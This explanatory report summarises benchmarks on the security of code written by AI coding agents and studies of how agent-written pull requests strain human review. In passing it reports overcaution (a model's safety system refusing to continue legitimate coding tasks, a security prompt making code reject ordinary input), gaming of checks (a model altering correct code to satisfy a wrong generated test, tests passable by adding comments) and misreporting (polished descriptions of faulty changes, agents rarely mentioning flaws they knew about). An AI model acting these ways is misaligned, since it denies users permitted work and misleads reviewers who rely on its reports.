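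Avoiding a flaw once was weak evidence that a model would avoid it again. Claude Fable 5 did best on this measure too, but it passed both sets of tests on all three versions of a vulnerability in only 12 percent of cases. Writing more of the project had mixed effects. GPT-5.6 Sol's functional-and-secure rate rose from 20.0 percent when it wrote only the missing function to 30.7 percent when it rebuilt a larger part of the project, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7 to 16.0 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code may reproduce the original flaw by following the surrounding structure, whereas one writing a whole module has to design its own checks.

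### A flaw that passed 33 of the agent's own checks

In one LSCBench task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild the import feature of a program that manages configuration settings. Users upload an archive of YAML text files, and the program reads the settings from them. Under the specification, the program had to parse each file as YAML, but the agent could choose the parsing method.

Kimi K3 read 11 related files and wrote 207 lines of code. The normal build process needed a network connection, which it didn't have, so it compiled the project another way. It then wrote 27 checks. While running them, it found that a corrupt archive would appear to import successfully even though nothing had been imported. It fixed the problem and added six more checks. The code passed all 33, as well as the 14 hidden functional tests.

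Kimi K3's code failed all four hidden security tests because it used the YAML library's default parser, which lets a file specify program components for the server to create. A malicious archive could therefore make the server write files or contact another computer. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both avoided this flaw by using the library's safe parser, which rejects such requests. Kimi K3's own tests covered broken archives but not malicious ones.

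More work of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because across the benchmark, a model's secure solutions mostly took about as many steps as its insecure ones.

### Which weaknesses agents avoid

The agents did best where the protection was part of ordinary careful programming, and worst where it depended on a rule that the specification didn't state. This table combines the results of all six models:

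| Type of weakness | What safe code has to do | Vulnerabilities | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for the data | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and uploads | Keep files inside the permitted folder | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop user input from running as code or commands | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Stop loaded data from creating arbitrary program objects | 7 | 19.0% |
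| Access control | Check that this user may do this | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Refuse harmful or excessive input | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch forbidden addresses for a user | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Leave private data out of the output | 8 | 0.7% |

The last two rows cover only 15 vulnerabilities, so their exact percentages mean little, but the failures are consistent. Only one of the 144 attempts at the information-exposure tasks was both functional and secure.

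Success rates also sometimes differed widely within a type. In the injection group, the agents succeeded on 34.7 percent of tasks where user input could run as an operating-system command, but only 4.9 percent of those where it could run as program code. The first kind often has a standard fix, which is to pass the command's parts as a list instead of a single line of text. Claude Fable 5 did this unprompted in one task and explained that it would prevent injection.

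One of the information-exposure tasks came from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agents had to write a small block of settings that included a password. All six followed the pattern of the neighbouring settings, so the program printed the password in its reports, which users often publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that the new settings appeared in the report and treated this as a success. The official fix marked the key and the password so that the program would never print them. According to the specification, this section of the settings appears in the output, so the agents' reading was understandable, but a careful programmer would probably have asked whether that included the password.

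### Reminding the agent about security

The researchers reran four of the models with one extra sentence in every task, asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were both functional and secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, GLM-5.3's from 21.3 to 38.2 percent, and Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0 to 37.6 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only 1.1 points. The share of solutions that were functional, whether or not they were secure, changed by no more than 3.2 points for any model.

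A one-sentence security reminder raised three of the models' scores by 15.6 to 21.5 points, which suggests that they could already avoid many of these flaws but didn't unless someone mentioned security. With the reminder, these three reached about 50 percent on memory safety, file paths and deserialisation. They still almost never succeeded on information exposure or request forgery, probably because a general reminder doesn't specify which data is private or which addresses are off limits. The user can supply those rules. For the library, a sentence such as "members may see only their own loans" would be more useful than a request for secure code.

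### What the 25 percent figure means

Every LSCBench task comes from a place where the original code had a serious flaw. Most code doesn't involve decisions that could introduce one, so the results don't mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable. Nobody has measured what share of changes are as difficult as these tasks, but suppose that 40 of a team's 1,000 changes are and the rest carry no security risk. If the agent gets a quarter of the 40 right, 30 of the 1,000 changes, or 3 percent, will be insecure.

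The researchers also favoured hard cases among the publicly recorded flaws. They ranked candidates by project size and by how many files and lines the official fix changed, then mostly chose the hardest in each language. They didn't rank the Java cases from the experts' companies this way.

Claude Fable 5 passed both sets of tests on 113 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 111. Each model had one attempt per task, so the order of the top two could easily change in a second run.

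The benchmark counted some of Claude Fable 5's attempts as failures because Anthropic's safety system refused to continue. Wu and colleagues don't report how many, but only 40 of the model's attempts failed the functional tests for any reason. Even if all 40 were refusals that would otherwise have produced working, secure code, the functional-and-secure rate would have been 34 percent. A refusal is still a failure for the user, though it doesn't put insecure code into a product.

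Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was one of the models compared. It ranked in the middle, so there is no obvious sign of an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### Why another study reports 87 percent

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (October 2026), Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks from CWEval, an older benchmark. The agent attempted each task five times, and 86.7 percent of the attempts were both functional and secure.

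The difference is probably due mainly to the tasks. Each CWEval task is to write one function, with an average of ten lines of code, while the shortest LSCBench tasks average 155 lines and the longest 4,120. The security rule is also almost explicit in some CWEval tasks. One is to write a function that redirects visitors only within an approved domain, so an agent that ignores the rule hasn't completed the task. LSCBench's specifications leave out any behaviour that separates the safe version from the flawed one.

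*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a third benchmark, shows how similar scores can have different causes. Its 105 tasks come from C and C++ projects, and each is based on the exact change in which a developer introduced a memory flaw. The agent starts from the code as it was just before that change and receives a description of the feature the developer was adding. The best of the main combinations tested, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that was both functional and secure on 23.8 percent of the tasks.

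| Benchmark | Agent | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval (48 tasks) | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 92% |
| LSCBench | Claude Code with Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 28% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |

The two Claude Code results have nearly the same functional rate, so they differ almost entirely in security. On SecureVibeBench, more than half of the code didn't work. That benchmark also counts code as insecure if a scanner reports a new risk, even though scanners are often wrong. The models differ too, and no study has run the same agent on all three benchmarks, so the effect of the tasks can't be isolated exactly.

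CWEval scores do show progress on short functions. In *MACGEN*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o on all 119 CWEval tasks. It scored 50.4 percent with a simple prompt and 70.6 percent with help from separate planning, security and review agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.2 percent on the same tasks with only a simple prompt.

Results from Veracode, which sells security scanning, are less encouraging. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56 percent across more than 100 models, almost unchanged from the year before. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* page, the latest round tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 68 percent.

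The models had no agent tools, and the prompts didn't mention security. The figures measure only security, not whether the code works. An average over a changing set of models can stay flat while the best ones improve. Veracode also has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need more scanning.

The results also varied widely with the task. Models passed 63 percent of Python tasks but 30 percent of Java tasks. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a 15 percent pass rate for cross-site scripting, in which a website displays a user's text in a way that lets it run as code in someone else's browser. Models also did badly on Java in LSCBench, but much of the difference between languages there came from the kinds of weakness in each language's tasks. The same may be true of Veracode's tests.

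### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents read the surrounding code to learn how a project does things, and they can learn its mistakes too. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in November 2026 by keeping each task the same and changing only the security of the code around it.

In the first setting, agents built the server side of a small web application. The 96 tasks combined 24 applications with four programming frameworks. In two sets of runs, the project folder also held up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need. These neighbours were secure in one set, and in the other they had flaws of a kind that the new application could also have. A third set had no neighbours.

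Insecure neighbours lowered the functional-and-secure rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4, a difference of 7.8 points. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.5 points.

The second setting used real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code at the site of a known memory flaw and had the agent replace it. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate was 35.4 points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91 to 42 percent.

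The 35.4-point effect compares insecure code with secure code, so the matching figure from the first setting is 7.8 points, not 3.4. The effect was probably larger in the real projects because the agents had to study the surrounding code to complete the task. The researchers also chose these tasks because similar code existed elsewhere in the project. There were only 20 tasks, from five projects, and code counted as functional if it compiled. The size of the effect in ordinary work is therefore uncertain, but its direction was the same for every model.

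The agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to the task. When the neighbouring applications had unrelated types of flaw, the new code's security changed little and in no consistent direction. In the library's code, if the renewal page doesn't check who owns a loan, an agent adding a page for returning books may leave out the same check. A flaw in the code that resizes book covers is much less likely to affect the new page.

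Instructions changed how much the agents copied. In the C and C++ projects, telling them to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings to 39–55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving a general security reminder, reduced it to 11–32 points. But in the web applications, the warning about bugs also made agents learn less from secure surrounding code than when told to follow the style. It seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good examples from bad.

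The researchers then asked three of the models about the insecure C and C++ code they had just written. They put two questions in separate copies of the conversation:

- Asked whether the code contained any bugs, the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9 percent of cases.
- Asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5 percent of cases.

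A model's later explanation of its choice may not give the true cause, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison. The first result suggests that a separate review step could catch many copied flaws. However, the researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed, so the experiment doesn't show how often the question would produce false alarms on secure code. Unless asked, the models rarely mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern about it in 11.8 percent of its closing messages on insecure code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

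Copied flaws can also build up, because each one becomes another example for the next agent to copy. Sun and colleagues didn't measure this because they studied only a single round of changes, but this risk is a good reason to fix a known flaw before giving an agent related work.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are code that other people have published. A model sometimes generates a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if models often generate the same false name, an attacker may notice and publish a malicious package under it. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine or ends up in the product.

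Functional tests may not reveal a malicious package, since it can also do the job the agent installed it for. The simplest protection is to let agents install only packages from an approved list. Otherwise, someone should check every new package in the diff, including who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether the project needs it. Veracode recommends software that looks for known vulnerabilities in a project's packages, and a filter that blocks suspicious packages before installation. A newly published malicious package may not yet be on any list of known problems. LSCBench did not test this risk, because its agents had no network access and the packages they needed were already installed.

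### What each kind of check catches

**Prompts** can prevent flaws from being written and take almost no effort to add. The LSCBench reminder brought large gains, but a prompt can also make an agent overcautious. When Al Mamun and Uddin asked Claude Code for secure code, the share of attempts that passed the security tests rose from 87.1 to 91.2 percent, but the share that passed the functional tests fell from 94.2 to 88.8 percent. The share that passed both rose by only 1.2 points.

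In another of their experiments, a smaller model received descriptions of relevant weaknesses before writing a function that stores information about a web request. Its code blocked the characters an attacker would need but also rejected ordinary lists of languages such as "US English, then any English". Functional tests should therefore always run after a security prompt.

**Scanners** look for risky patterns in code without running it. They can cover a whole project quickly, including code that no test reaches. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of 120 programs that the scanner Semgrep had flagged. They judged 11.4 percent to be vulnerable, 39.0 percent to be risky under certain conditions, and 49.6 percent to be false alarms. A scanner can recognise a dangerous function, but it usually can't detect that a program wrongly lets one library member see another's loans.

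**Security tests** can check rules that aren't built into a scanner, for example by logging in as one member and requesting another member's loan. A successful attack is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a scanner's alert, but the tests cover only the attacks that someone thought of.

The tests themselves need checking. LSCBench's experts rejected many of the original security tests for the benchmark's public cases because the tests searched the source code for certain words instead of attacking the program. An agent could have passed some of them by adding a comment. The experts' replacement tests had to fail on the flawed version and pass on the fixed one. The researchers also pasted the official fix into the flawed code as comments, which have no effect on the program, and dropped any task whose security tests then passed.

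Agents can write security tests too. Al Mamun and Uddin's system, SecGent, looks up likely weaknesses for a task in the CWE catalogue and writes one functional test and one security test before it writes any code. It keeps a revision only if the revision passes a test that the earlier version failed and still passes every test that the earlier version passed. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent scored 93.3 percent on the 48 tasks, compared with 87.9 percent for Claude Code with the security prompt.

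The tests helped mostly by making the code work. Across five models, 71 of the revisions that SecGent kept turned a failing program into one that was functional and secure. A failed build or functional test, not a security test alone, prompted 65 of those revisions. Another 11 revisions made functional and secure programs fail, often because the generated test was wrong. One test expected a folder's own name to appear in a list of its contents, so the model changed correct code to add a fake entry.

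**Expert review** is the check best suited to unstated rules, because an expert can ask who will see a report or which files a server should be allowed to open. It is also the slowest, and none of these studies measures how many flaws it catches. LSCBench's five security experts spent 20 to 45 minutes on each vulnerability, but they were reviewing the benchmark's tests and specifications. They also examined 120 failed attempts to find out why the agents went wrong, but they already knew those attempts had failed.

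Using more than one AI model could also help, since different models avoided different flaws. In LSCBench, the best single model succeeded on 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one of the six models succeeded on 198. None succeeded on the other 252. To benefit from using several models, a team would need a way to recognise the secure version, which the study did with its hidden tests.

The checks also depend on one another. An expert who notices that members can see one another's loans can write a security test that checks for this flaw on every later change. The expert can also state in the project's instruction file that members may see only their own loans.

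### Is human-written code any safer?

None of these studies gives a fair human baseline. Chen and colleagues aimed to put agents in the same situation as the developers who had introduced the flaws, but they chose the tasks because the developers had made a mistake, so the original human code would score zero for security on every one. The same is true of LSCBench, where the original code contains the flaw by design. The agents avoided some of these mistakes, but that doesn't show that they are safer than people, because neither benchmark includes tasks that the developers got right and an agent might get wrong.

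The official fixes in LSCBench score 100 percent, but the comparison favors them. The people who wrote them already knew about the flaws, and the researchers kept only tasks on which the official fix passed.

SecureVibeBench includes one direct comparison between agents and human developers. On average, 4.9 percent of the agents' attempts worked and avoided the original flaw but raised a scanner alert that was absent from the code before the change. When the researchers used the developers' finished code as the baseline instead, the figure fell to 2.6 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers introduced fewer problems than the agents. The evidence is weak because about half of the alerts were false, and because the comparison starts from the agents' alerts and could miss problems found only in the developers' code.

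A fair test would choose tasks without knowing who had made mistakes on them. Developers and agents would get the same specification, tools and chance to run their code, and be scored on the same hidden tests. Some of the developers should work with an agent, since many developers now write code that way.

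## How much human review AI-written changes demand

Most projects still expect a person to read a change before it merges, and agents have made changes much easier to produce than to read. GitHub counted over 17 million agentic pull requests in June 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of merged pull requests on public GitHub projects grew almost linearly from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above that trend from early 2025. Growth in the number of new projects also sped up, but by less.

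### A queue of pull requests

Suppose a team's reviewers can check 40 changes a week, and its developers, now using agents, submit 50. The team still delivers only 40 changes a week however fast the agents write, and the backlog grows by 10 a week. After 12 weeks, 120 changes are waiting. If the reviewers take changes in order, a one-line fix submitted that day would wait about three weeks to merge.

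If the reviewers halve the time they spend on each change, they can check 80 a week and clear the backlog in four weeks. But this only saves time overall if they still find the faults. Suppose 5 of every 50 changes are faulty and a careful review catches 4 of them. If the quicker review catches only 2, then 3 faulty changes in every 50 are merged instead of 1. Those faults lead to bug reports later, and the fixes need reviewing as well.

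Changes that reviewers send back also lengthen the queue. If reviewers return 13 percent of changes at each review, and every returned change needs another full review with the same chance of being returned, 50 new changes require about 57 reviews (50/0.87). If reviewers return 25 percent, they require about 67.

Some real teams are worse off than the one in this example. Votazz (2026) cites a survey by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that describes teams with 30 pull requests a day and six reviewers. At half an hour per review, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on other people's changes. The software developer Armin Ronacher argues that when one part of the process becomes much faster, a team has to restrict what enters it, as some open-source projects now do.

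### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues' study of over 100,000 developers gives the most detailed account of where the extra output goes. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They did this because developers tend to take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, which would bias a simple comparison of people who use agents with people who don't. They took the comparison from the previous year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

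They then compared how each pair's weekly output changed. These are the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
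| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Developers who adopted sync agents, which work alongside them in real time, changed more than eight times as many lines as before but made only a fifth more releases. With async agents, the gains don't shrink in the same way at the pull-request stage, probably because these agents open pull requests themselves.

Before adoption, the output of adopters and their matches followed similar trends. The researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI to see how much of the effect came from people adopting tools during busy periods. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any machine, raised commits by 23 percent, compared with 109 percent for sync agents. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the increase.

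However, the 741 percent figure averages each developer's own percentage change, so people who previously wrote little strongly influence it. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 percent, but the total rises by only 11 percent. The increase in commits from sync agents was 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and 62 percent among the most active. Agents also write wordier code than people, which inflates the line count but not the number of releases.

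The release figure is less reliable than it looks because it covers only developers who had already made a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, and it differs greatly between tools. Claude Code users made 29 percent more releases, while the estimated changes for GitHub's sync agent and Codex were close to zero.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the model multiplies the next stage's output by:

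(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula predicts 54 percent more files, close to the measured 51 percent. Under the formula, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 percent. Sync agents exceeded that limit because they also do some of the work of later stages, such as coordinating edits across several files. The researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if agents take over more of those stages.

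The model assumes an agent's output is worth nothing until a person reviews it. The study didn't measure review time. Its results are consistent with a review bottleneck, but testing, design decisions or a lack of users could produce the same pattern.

A lack of users seems to matter. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Faster review wouldn't have helped those apps find an audience.

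### What happened to review inside companies

Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026), measured review directly in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The August version of their paper covers about 300 million events, including code changes, tasks in the planning software Jira and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

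Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had adopted with those that hadn't yet. The comparison is valid if the two groups would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because when a firm adopted often depended on how long its legal and security approvals took.

Adopting agents raised lines of code added by 30 percent and the number of pull requests by 23 percent. These effects are smaller than those in Demirer and colleagues' study, partly because not everyone at a firm starts using a tool when the firm adopts it. The number of tasks completed didn't rise significantly, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks also hadn't become noticeably larger, based on a model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

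Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Cross (2026), in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, reports that the time from opening a pull request to merging it rose 49 percent and that formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a 13 percent baseline. The 49 percent figure includes the time a change waits for a reviewer, although it is often called "review time".

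A November revision of the paper extends the data to August 2026 and separates waiting from reviewing. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates for 655 firms:

| After a firm adopted agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before review starts | +59.9% |
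| Time from the start of review to approval | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |

The active review time probably includes pauses while the author and reviewer wait for each other. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7 percent and the active review time for each rose by 58.5 percent, so if all that time were work, the labour spent on review would have more than doubled. It rose by only 43.4 percent.

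The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had written only days earlier that most teams respond to the large volume of code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revision. He still cautions that firms that pay to analyse their engineering work may be unusually disciplined, and that a count of bug reports doesn't show how many serious failures reached customers.

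Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. A five-year forecast in this field deserves little confidence, but the difference between the two projections gives managers a strong reason to push for faster approval. Woodruff points out that approval times fall whether people review more efficiently or simply read less.

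### Other measurements of speed

Faros, which sells engineering analytics, reports a larger increase in review time. According to Dubach, Faros's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers showed that teams with high AI adoption merged 98 percent more pull requests and had 91 percent longer review times, with no change in standard measures of software delivery. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address* (2026) cites a later Faros figure, a 441 percent increase in median review time. Faros's customers aren't a random sample, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, so these figures are weaker evidence of causation than Chen and Stratton's.

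The conclusion can also depend on whether review time includes the wait for a reviewer. In one benchmark, AI-assisted pull requests waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer to start. As the software vendor Larridin explains, this doesn't mean the review itself took 5.3 times as long. A long wait may call for fewer incoming changes or a different division of work among reviewers, while a long review may call for smaller changes.

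The amount of code produced also exaggerates the benefit of AI. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but their real productivity had risen by only about 12 percent from their own level a year earlier. GitClear acknowledges that some of that increase may be because stronger developers are more likely to use AI.

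Developers' impressions are less reliable than such records. Dubach describes a randomised trial from July 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but developers may still misjudge how much time they save.

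### What reviewers object to

AI-written changes take longer to review partly because they are larger. LinearB, another analytics vendor, examined more than 8 million pull requests and found that AI-assisted ones were 2.6 times as large as human-written ones. An earlier analysis by Jellyfish found that they contained only 18 percent more code. The companies may count AI assistance differently, and agents have taken on larger tasks over time, so neither figure reliably predicts what a particular team will see.

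By one count, reviewers go through 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. The difference is modest, and larger changes would probably need more rounds whoever wrote them. A round can involve anything from a request to rename a variable to the discovery of a serious fault.

Some objections are about maintainability. Cross lists overly long or complicated functions, repeated code, logic errors that get past basic tests, and functions that work but break the team's conventions. In the library's code, for example, an agent might write its own function for comparing dates although the project already has one that handles time zones. The new function could pass every test but leave the team with two versions to maintain. A reviewer who knows the project would object to the duplication, which others might miss.

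It is harder to establish why maintainers reject changes outright, because GitHub lets them close a pull request without giving a reason. The code may be wrong, someone else may have fixed the bug first, or the maintainers may not want the feature. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that maintainers more often merge narrow, well-defined changes, which suggests that scope matters as well as correctness. A rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how often the code is defective. A low rate can be just as misleading if nobody looked closely at the merged changes.

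### Changes that nobody reviews

Votazz cites a 2026 study of popular GitHub projects in which 61 percent of agentic pull requests had no recorded review by the time they were merged or closed. The figure includes pull requests that maintainers closed without merging, so it does not measure how much merged code went unread. An unreviewed change may also have passed automated tests, and some changes, such as spelling corrections in documentation, need very little attention.

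*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines a company where the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. Vaughan (2026) reports that the study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months, during which the share written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent. The company was under unusual pressure because in June 2025 it had publicly committed to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. Such a target rewards people for splitting up work and approving it quickly, so the company's experience may reflect the effects of the target as much as those of the agents.

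Review also seems to be becoming less thorough where agents aren't involved. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects with no recorded agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. Some of these 228 developers may have used AI privately, which would make the effect of agents look smaller than it was.

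Awan's results differ from Chen and Stratton's, in which reviews became slower and drew more comments. Awan studied open-source projects, where maintainers are often volunteers and can ignore a pull request indefinitely. A company has usually asked for the work and pays someone to get it merged. The setting may explain the difference, and neither result is a safe prediction for the other kind of project.

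### When agents don't add to the burden

Some organisations have increased their output without an obvious loss of quality. LeadDev reports on a University of Chicago study in which organisations that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39 percent more pull requests, with no significant rise in the share that developers soon had to reverse. The study compared 24 organisations using the agent with eight similar ones that weren't. It counted merged changes rather than finished features, and early reversals wouldn't include faults that take months to appear.

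Agents can also do work that reviewers would otherwise have to request or do themselves, such as writing a test that reproduces a bug, although someone still has to check that the test expects the right answer. Awan found small but consistent improvements on all three measures of testing after developers began working with agents, compared with the control group.

An AI reviewer may also do some of the review work. Jellyfish compared 18 of its developers who used one with 54 who didn't, over 53 days in early 2026. The users submitted 38.2 pull requests each and waited 0.2 hours for a first review, compared with 18.4 pull requests and 0.6 hours for the others. However, the waiting time counts reviews by bots, so the shorter wait may only reflect how quickly the bot responds.

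The size of the changes may matter more. Pull requests averaged 268 lines for developers who used the AI reviewer and 1,481 for those who didn't. Multiplying by the number of pull requests gives roughly 10,000 lines per user and 27,000 per non-user. Users submitted twice as many changes but a little over a third as much code, which would make their colleagues' work easier whatever the AI reviewer found. Jellyfish acknowledges that the two groups may have differed in other ways.

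### Review that leaves no record

All these studies rely on what people do in a pull request, but much of the checking now happens earlier. Demirer and colleagues describe developers who watch a sync agent work, read its intermediate results and approve its edits before anything reaches GitHub.

A pull request's review record may not show how closely the developer checked the change beforehand. Suppose the library's developer watches her agent fix the renewal bug, rejects its first edit, asks which time zone it is using and makes it add a test. Half an hour later she opens a pull request, and a colleague approves it after two minutes with no comments. The record shows only the colleague's brief review, and it could look the same if she had accepted everything the agent did without reading it.

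A developer working alone might check a change in the agent's session and merge it without a pull-request review, so it would count as unreviewed. Plans the developer rejects also leave no trace in the pull request. Counts of comments, rounds and unreviewed merges can therefore understate how much human attention a change received, especially as more checking moves into the agent's session. Estimates of review labour can be too low for the same reason, because an hour spent questioning an agent may count as coding or not appear at all.

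However, checking during the session doesn't fully replace a second reader. The developer who gave the agent its task may share its misunderstanding of the rule, and after following its reasoning for half an hour, she may find the result more convincing than a colleague would. A harness could attach a short record of the session to the pull request, listing what she rejected, what she tested and which files she read. The colleague could then concentrate on what she hadn't checked.

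### Polished descriptions and the reviewer's understanding

The largest change Awan found was in pull-request descriptions, which became 76.8 percent longer after developers started working with agents. A good description saves a reviewer time by explaining what the change is for and how the author tested it. Clear writing also used to be some evidence that the author had thought about the change, but an agent can write a clear description of code that is wrong.

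The agent that misread the library's limit of three loan periods and allowed three renewals might describe its change as, "Limits each book to three loan periods, as requested. Tests cover the last permitted renewal and the first refused one." The description matches the request and the tests pass, so a reviewer who only checks the description against the request will find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to work out that the rule allows only two renewals and compare that number with the code.

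Awan measured the length of descriptions, but not their accuracy or their effect on reviewers, so we don't know how often reviewers approve faulty code because its description is polished. Reading the diff before the description is a simple precaution, but it's harder with a large change because the reviewer needs the description to know where to start.

The need to understand the code also limits how many people can review it. According to Woodruff, 82.8 percent of reviews in the November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper came from someone already familiar with the code. A firm can't clear its review backlog just by hiring, because new reviewers first have to learn how the system works. Until recently, developers learned much of this by writing the code. If agents write most of it, fewer people may know each part well enough to review it, unless teams set aside time to read the agents'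 code.

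## Deciding which changes get reviewed and who answers for them

A maintainer with more pull requests than she has time to review has to decide what to do with each one before reading the code. She can review it now, ask for a better explanation, pass it to someone who knows that part of the program, leave it in the queue or close it. She has little to go on except the description, the size of the diff, the test results and what she knows of the contributor. If an agent wrote the change, a fluent description and passing tests are weak evidence that a person has thought about it.

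### What makes a change reviewable

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten such pull requests. The researchers define reviewability as how far a pull request provides the context, evidence, limited scope and accountable human involvement that reviewers need to review it productively. Respondents looked for a clear intent, a limited scope, validation beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answers questions, and a named person who will own the code after the merge.

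Most respondents set conditions before they would start reading. About two-thirds wanted the tests to pass first, 56.9 percent wanted a clear description, and 41.8 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2 percent said they applied the same criteria regardless of who or what wrote the change. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9 percent), followed by very large, undivided changes and missing tests (51 percent each).

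A change can be easy to review and still be wrong. The misreading of the library's three-period limit could have come in a short, clearly explained pull request with tests and an owner. A correct change can also be nearly impossible to review if nobody explains what it is for.

When a change lacks explanation, testing or ownership, the reviewer has to supply it. Rahman and colleagues call this work "reviewability debt". One respondent objected to changes that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. The survey records what people say they do, and many of its questions mentioned low-effort AI submissions, which may have made respondents sound stricter than they are.

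### Two pull requests

Suppose the library publishes its lending software as open source, and two strangers each use an agent to prepare a pull request. Both changes pass the project's tests.

| | "Allow renewal on the due date" | "Improve loan handling" |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Links to the member's complaint and the lending rule | Promises cleaner, more robust code |
| Scope | One changed line and one new test | 1,900 changed lines in 23 files |
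| Validation | The new test failed before the fix; the contributor also tried a renewal just before midnight in the library's time zone | The existing tests pass |
| Response | Answers a question about time zones the same day | Answers it with another 600 lines of generated code |
| Owner | The contributor will fix any problems, and a maintainer has agreed to look after the code | Nobody |

A maintainer could review the first change in a few minutes. The second touches 23 files, and she would have to work out why before she could judge whether any of the changes were right. She can reasonably ask the contributor to explain it and split it up before she reads any of it, even though some of the code may be good.

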